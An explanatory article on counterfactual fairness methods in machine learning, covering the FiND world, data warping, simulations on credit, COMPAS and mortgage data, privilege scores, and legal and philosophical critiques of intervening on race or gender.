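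American employment law has a similar defence. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on general tests for its better jobs, which excluded Black applicants far more often than white ones. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that the requirements were related to job performance. Congress later wrote the defence into statute as "business necessity". Duke Power could have kept the diploma requirement if it had proved that the diploma mattered for the work, even though race affected who had one.

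The legal argument works for direct effects but fails for many indirect ones. This failure does not show that path-specific fairness describes the law correctly. Courts decide whether an employer needs a particular rule, such as a diploma requirement, not whether the path from race through schooling is fair in general. An American employer that proves business necessity can still lose if the claimant shows that a less discriminatory alternative exists and the employer refuses to adopt it. A legal defence may also mean only that the employer is not responsible for correcting the earlier injustice. Bothmann and colleagues could still argue on moral grounds that Ben deserves to be treated as Anna's equal, but the argument they offered was legal.

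Leininger and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that Bothmann, Peters and Bischl had since added an adjusted definition of the FiND world (Definition 3.7) for cases where people judge certain path-specific effects to be acceptable. Leininger and colleagues use the stricter version for ease of presentation. The adjusted definition deletes only the arrows that make up unacceptable paths, so the disagreement with path-specific fairness is now about which paths are unacceptable.

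An example in *Privilege Scores* shows how such a dispute might go. A bank predicts that Amina, a fictional mortgage applicant, has a 0.3 probability of repaying, and rejects her. In a world without gender discrimination, the prediction would be 0.97. The bank replies that the gap comes from her career path, based on whether she has a science or engineering degree and a leadership role, and that this is a valid reason to expect a higher risk. Amina can answer that part of the gap remains after accounting for her career. A causal graph can show how much of the gap runs through her career, but not whether the bank's reply justifies that part. That depends on why women in her position end up with different degrees and jobs, and on whether a lender has to make up for it.

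### Can anyone intervene on race or gender?

All of these definitions assume that the effects of race and gender can be isolated, and some scholars reject that assumption. In the best-known criticism, *Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues against defining discrimination as the effect of race on a decision when everything else about the person stays the same. A 1984 television sketch illustrates that definition. In it, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to see how people treat him. The definition presupposes that a person's race could be changed without changing anything else about them.

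If race is a social category, it is doubtful that a person's race can be changed while everything else stays the same. If a man's race were changed from Black to white but he kept the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, the name and degree would no longer have the same social meaning, so more than his race would have changed. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart argued in 2021 that social categories often cannot be manipulated in this way. If they are right, there may be no fact about what would have happened to Jamal had he been white, and so no counterfactual outcome to compare with his actual one, as counterfactual fairness requires.

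Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker reply that they intervene only on the effects of the protected attribute, not on the attribute itself. These effects include a woman's savings, the amount of credit she applies for and the outcome. Their method therefore requires imagining her with different savings, which is ordinary, but not imagining her as a man.

This answers the objection as it applies to Eddie Murphy's make-up, but the criticism goes further. According to a 2019 essay in the online magazine Phenomenal World, Kohler-Hausmann is questioning the nodes and one-directional arrows of causal diagrams themselves. The Munich graph still contains an arrow from ethnicity to prior offences. If exposure to heavy policing is part of what it is to be Black in America, and not a consequence of it, one cannot delete that arrow without changing the defendant's ethnicity. It is also unclear what ethnicity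 would be in a world where it made no difference to anyone's schooling, income or treatment by the police.

A later essay in Phenomenal World (2020) accuses researchers who compute direct effects of race of presenting moral and political judgements as statistical results. This charge is weaker against the Munich group, who say openly that their imagined world rests on normative choices.

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl could go further and drop the causal claim. The FiND world would then be a rule for making up for group differences that society has decided should not count. The rule would treat Ben, who is in group B, like the person with the same rank in group A. It makes sense whatever race turns out to be, and people could argue for or against it on moral grounds. But they would have to give up their claim to satisfy counterfactual fairness, because that claim compares Ben with a twin whose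 group someone has changed. Counterfactual fairness therefore makes sense only if intervening on the attribute does, in which case such interventions were never a problem.

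## From 2023: estimating the fictitious world from data

The Munich group uses the same approach, treating Ben like the person with the same rank in group A, to estimate the FiND world in practice. Nobody can collect data from that world, so the group approximates it by altering real data. It calls this warping and calls the result the warped world. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker presented their method at a workshop in October 2023 and revised it in 2024. In the causal graph for their credit example, gender and age both affect how much an applicant asks for, whether the applicant has small savings, and whether the applicant is a good credit risk.

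### The same rank in another group

Suppose a woman's requested loan is at the 5% mark among women of her age. In the FiND world, she asks for the amount at the 5% mark among men of her age. The group calls the distributions that result from such changes rank-preserving interventional distributions. Estimating the full range of amounts for each gender at every age would take too much data, so Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker estimate only averages and work with people's deviations from them. Warping the loan amount takes five steps:

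1. Fit one model for women and one for men, each predicting the amount from age.
2. Subtract each person's predicted amount from the actual amount. The difference is the residual.
3. Find the woman's rank among the women's residuals.
4. Read off the men's residual at that rank.
5. Add it to the men's model's prediction for her age.

To take invented numbers, a 30-year-old woman asks for €2,500 and the women's model predicts €2,000. Her residual is €500, and 80% of women have a residual no higher than that. The men's residual at the 80% mark is €900, and the men's model predicts €2,600 at age 30. Her warped amount is €3,500. (The formulas in the 2023 workshop version have the sign of the residual reversed, which would turn her unusually large loan into an unusually small one. The 2024 revision corrects this.)

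The analyst then does the same for savings and finally for credit risk, feeding the already warped values into the men's model. Savings and risk each have only two values, so the models predict probabilities. Two women of the same age who both have small savings always get the same rank, even if one has far less than the other.

The shortcut also assumes that residuals are equally spread at every age. If women's loans varied by a few hundred euros at age 20 and several thousand at 60, a 20-year-old with the largest loan in her age group would rank near the middle of all women's residuals, and warping would make her look average.

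The finished dataset combines the men's original records with the women's warped ones. Warping also changes the women's outcomes, so a woman whom the bank recorded as a bad risk may now count as a good one. The analyst trains an ordinary prediction model on these data, without gender or a fairness constraint. When a new woman applies, the bank warps her loan amount and savings before running the model, but it leaves a man's details unchanged.

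### Testing the method on simulated borrowers

In a simulation, the researchers know the FiND world because they program it. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker ran theirs 1,000 times, each time with 10,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases. They compared warping with fairadapt, a method that Drago Plečko and Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2020. Fairadapt also preserves ranks, but it sets everyone's protected attribute to the reference value and estimates the distributions with quantile regression forests, a flexible method based on decision trees.

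They also tested both methods with a wrong causal graph. In this test, gender also affected age, but the graph used for the correction had no arrow from gender to age. The gaps in the table are differences between men's and women's average predicted probability of being a good risk.

| | Real world | Warping | Fairadapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, correct graph | 0.112 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| Middle 95% of runs | 0.097 to 0.128 | −0.015 to 0.012 | −0.027 to 0.029 |
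| Rank correlation with the FiND world, correct graph | – | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gap, wrong graph | 0.172 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| Rank correlation with the FiND world, wrong graph | – | 0.95 | 0.82 |

With the correct graph, both methods removed the gap almost entirely. The Munich authors conclude that fairadapt reduced discrimination less than warping did, but fairadapt's average gap was slightly closer to zero. Warping gave steadier results from run to run and ranked individuals more accurately. The ranking matters if a bank wants to find the people whom discrimination has harmed most.

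Even this advantage is hard to interpret. The simulator drew loan amounts from a gamma distribution and the two-valued variables from logistic models, and the warping models used the same forms. Fairadapt ran on its default settings and had to learn those forms from the data. A bank doesn't know which formula generated its customers' data, so a fair comparison would give warping the wrong formula at least some of the time. The paper lists trying other models and other graphs as future work.

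Using a graph with one missing arrow, a fairly mild mistake, left about a fifth of the original gap in place. Warping's rank correlation still rose, to 0.95, so an analyst can't take a good ranking as a sign that the graph is right. The simulation did not cover hidden common causes, which the method assumes are absent.

Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker also warped men to women's level, which worked nearly as well. They recommend moving the smaller group towards the larger one, since the larger group provides more data. This makes statistical sense, but the choice of reference group is supposed to be normative, and a bank that routinely followed the recommendation would make the majority the standard for everyone.

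They then applied the method to the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants. Every woman in the test set got a more favourable prediction, and women in their early twenties gained most. For one 22-year-old, the predicted probability of being a good risk rose from 0.58 to 0.79, largely because she no longer had small savings in the warped world. Accuracy for women rose from 71% to 75%, but the test set had only about 60 women, so the rise amounts to two or three people, and the outcomes had also been warped. They rightly warn against reading the rise as proof of a better model.

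### COMPAS after warping

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl applied warping to the COMPAS data, with white defendants as the reference group. They warped non-white defendants' prior offences, charge degree and reoffending. The largest change was for a non-white man of 63 with 23 prior offences. In the warped world he has 15, and his predicted risk of reoffending falls from 0.83 to 0.30.

The eight missing offences account for less than half of this fall. In the model trained on real data, each prior offence adds 0.15 to the log-odds of reoffending, so removing eight would lower his risk to about 0.60. The rest comes from switching to the model trained on warped data, where each offence adds only 0.05.

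This second effect also changes predictions for white defendants, although their own records stay the same. The prediction for a white woman of 50 with 30 prior offences drops from 0.94 to 0.53. Predictions tend to rise for defendants without a record, for example from 0.15 to 0.22 for a non-white man of 54. Non-white defendants' predictions fall by 9.2 percentage points on average, but 24% of them rise. White defendants' predictions hardly change on average.

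A court that adopted these predictions would therefore rate some non-white defendants as more dangerous than it does now, although the method is meant to remove the effects of their ethnicity. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because if heavier policing makes a long record a poorer guide to risk, a clean record may be less reassuring too. But the result depends on whether the weight of a prior offence should fall by two thirds. If warping works as intended, non-white defendants' outcomes now depend on their records in the same way as white defendants' outcomes do, so a model fitted to white defendants alone should also give a weight near 0.05. Fitting that model would be a useful check, because errors in the estimated ranks could also weaken the link between priors and reoffending.

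One reason to suspect such errors is that the authors model prior offences with a Poisson distribution, in which the spread grows with the average, while their residual method assumes a constant spread.

The method gives the man of 63 the 15 prior offences that it assigns to a white man of his age at the same rank. The experiment can't show that he would have had 15 without discrimination, because the causal graph is only an illustration and Bothmann, Peters and Bischl had no true FiND world to compare with. It does show how strongly the method can change individual scores, and that not all the changes go in the direction the group averages suggest.

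### Do the trade-offs disappear?

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann argue that in the FiND world, the group fairness measures that conflict over COMPAS all agree, and accuracy no longer conflicts with fairness.

Their argument for the first part is short. Let A be the protected attribute, X* a person's features in the FiND world and Y* the outcome there. No arrow leads from A to X* or Y*, and they assume that nothing in the graph affects A either. A is therefore statistically independent of X* and Y* together. A model that uses only X* produces predictions Ŷ* that depend on nothing else, so A is also independent of Ŷ* and Y* together. It follows that

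- P(Ŷ* | A) = P(Ŷ*), which is demographic parity
- P(Ŷ* | Y*, A) = P(Ŷ* | Y*), which is equalized odds
- P(Y* | Ŷ*, A) = P(Y* | Ŷ*), which is predictive parity

The derivation is sound, but it also requires the groups to be alike in their background variables. If Black applicants are younger on average for some reason outside the graph, and age affects the outcome, the groups' outcomes will differ even with every arrow from race removed.

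Leininger and colleagues tried this on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. They warped the loan amount, its purpose, the applicant's debt ratio and the lender's decision, and treated age and gender as background variables. In the table, 1 means the groups are equal on a measure, except in the last row, which gives the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen approved application above a randomly chosen rejected one.

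| | Real data | Fairadapt | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.809 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.840 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.823 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Predictive parity | 0.891 | 0.990 | 0.975 |
| AUC | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.713 |

All four measures improve together, with almost no loss of AUC. An obvious objection is that this result is built into the assumptions, because the impossibility theorem applies only when base rates differ, and in the FiND world they are equal by definition. Leininger and colleagues concede that the FiND world is one of the theorem's known exceptions. They say that assuming equal base rates is justified if the real differences come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection.

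Bothmann, Peters and Bischl give a moral reason for judging a model in a world where the theorem creates no conflict, but they don't overcome the theorem. The conflict returns once someone compares the predictions with what real people do. In the earlier example, the bank gives Ben and others like him a repayment probability of 0.60, and half of them default. Its predictions are calibrated in the FiND world but miscalibrated for group B in the real one. Whether calibration matters more in the FiND world or the real one is the old normative question, although it is now easier to see.

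Leininger and colleagues tested the claim about accuracy separately. They trained eleven models on real data, with an increasingly heavy penalty for any difference between the groups' average predictions. As the penalty grew, the models became less accurate on real test data but slightly more accurate on warped or fairadapt data. The researchers take this as a sign that the altered data approximate the FiND world.

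The rise in accuracy is weak evidence, because both methods had already removed the group difference from the test labels, so a model that stops predicting the difference will match those labels better. Changing randomly chosen rejections of Black applicants to approvals until the approval rates matched would probably produce the same improvement without any causal reasoning. The paper's simulation is more informative, because the models could also be scored on FiND-world data from the simulator, and their accuracy on that data rose with fairness too. No such data exist for Wisconsin.

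In the earlier simulation, warping with the wrong graph gave men and women favourable predictions at the same rate, yet women's false positive rate was 29% below men's. With the correct graph but women as the reference group, it was 44% above men's. Equal rates of favourable predictions therefore don't guarantee that the other measures agree in an estimated world, even though they must agree in the true FiND world.

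The mortgage study has another limitation, noted in a footnote. Its outcome is whether the lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. If merit is the probability of repaying, as in the Munich group's usual loan example, the study didn't estimate merit. The AUC of 0.71 measures how well a model reproduces lenders' decisions after correction for race, not how well it predicts defaults.

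### Privilege scores

Warping also supplies the fair-world predictions used to compute privilege scores, which are negative for people whom the protected attribute has left worse off. In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann and colleagues divide each score among the arrows that lead from the attribute to the recorded features. They warp one feature at a time, measure how much the real-world prediction changes, and average over every possible order of warping. The remainder comes from using a different model in the warped world and may reflect direct discrimination or features missing from the data.

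The 2025 preprint applied this to mortgage applications from three places and to the records of 22,407 American law students. In Louisiana, white applicants scored on average 0.22 higher than non-white applicants with otherwise identical features. The difference was 0.10 in Wisconsin and 0.04 in New York county. These scores again concern lenders' decisions.

The explanations differed greatly between the two kinds of data. Non-white applicants in Louisiana had an average score of −0.249, and the loan's amount and purpose and the applicant's debt together accounted for only −0.067 of it, leaving nearly three quarters unexplained. The graph has no variable for credit history, so nobody can tell from this result how much of the remainder is bias by lenders. For Black law students, the average score for passing the bar exam was −0.149, and −0.111 of that came through scores on the LSAT, the law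 school admission test.

The authors infer from the second result that policies for racial equality should aim to equalise LSAT scores. This goes further than their evidence. If the LSAT mostly reflects differences in earlier schooling, coaching for the test could raise scores without helping anyone pass the bar exam. The decomposition shows where in the assumed graph a disparity appears, which is a good reason to investigate there, but it doesn't test whether intervening there would reduce the disparity.

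Bothmann presented the 2026 version at the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in Montreal that June. It adds a test for whether real-world privilege is statistically significant. It also introduces multi-PS, a training method that extends the use of privilege scores from diagnosis to building models by making small scores one of a model's objectives.

### Other work up to 2026

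In a 2026 workshop paper listed by LMU Munich, *Attacking Counterfactually Fair Transformations: Increased Accuracy at the Cost of Individual Fairness*, Rittel and Bothmann looked at how such methods can fail. This matters in practice because a lender that expects extra defaults from people like Ben has a financial motive to recover the lost accuracy.

Researchers outside Munich have mostly developed alternatives to warping, which appears to lack independent tests. *FairPFN* (2025) describes a pre-trained model that averages over plausible causal explanations of a dataset and removes the protected attribute's effect from its predictions. This could reduce reliance on a single hand-drawn graph. However, the evaluation on law school and census data still used assumed graphs, and the model removes only the effect of the attribute the user names. The Munich group similarly leaves the combined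 effects of several protected attributes, such as race and gender, to future work.

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, emphasise that counterfactual fairness involves unobservable outcomes, and that estimating them requires substantial further assumptions. Warping also assumes that Ben would have kept his rank.
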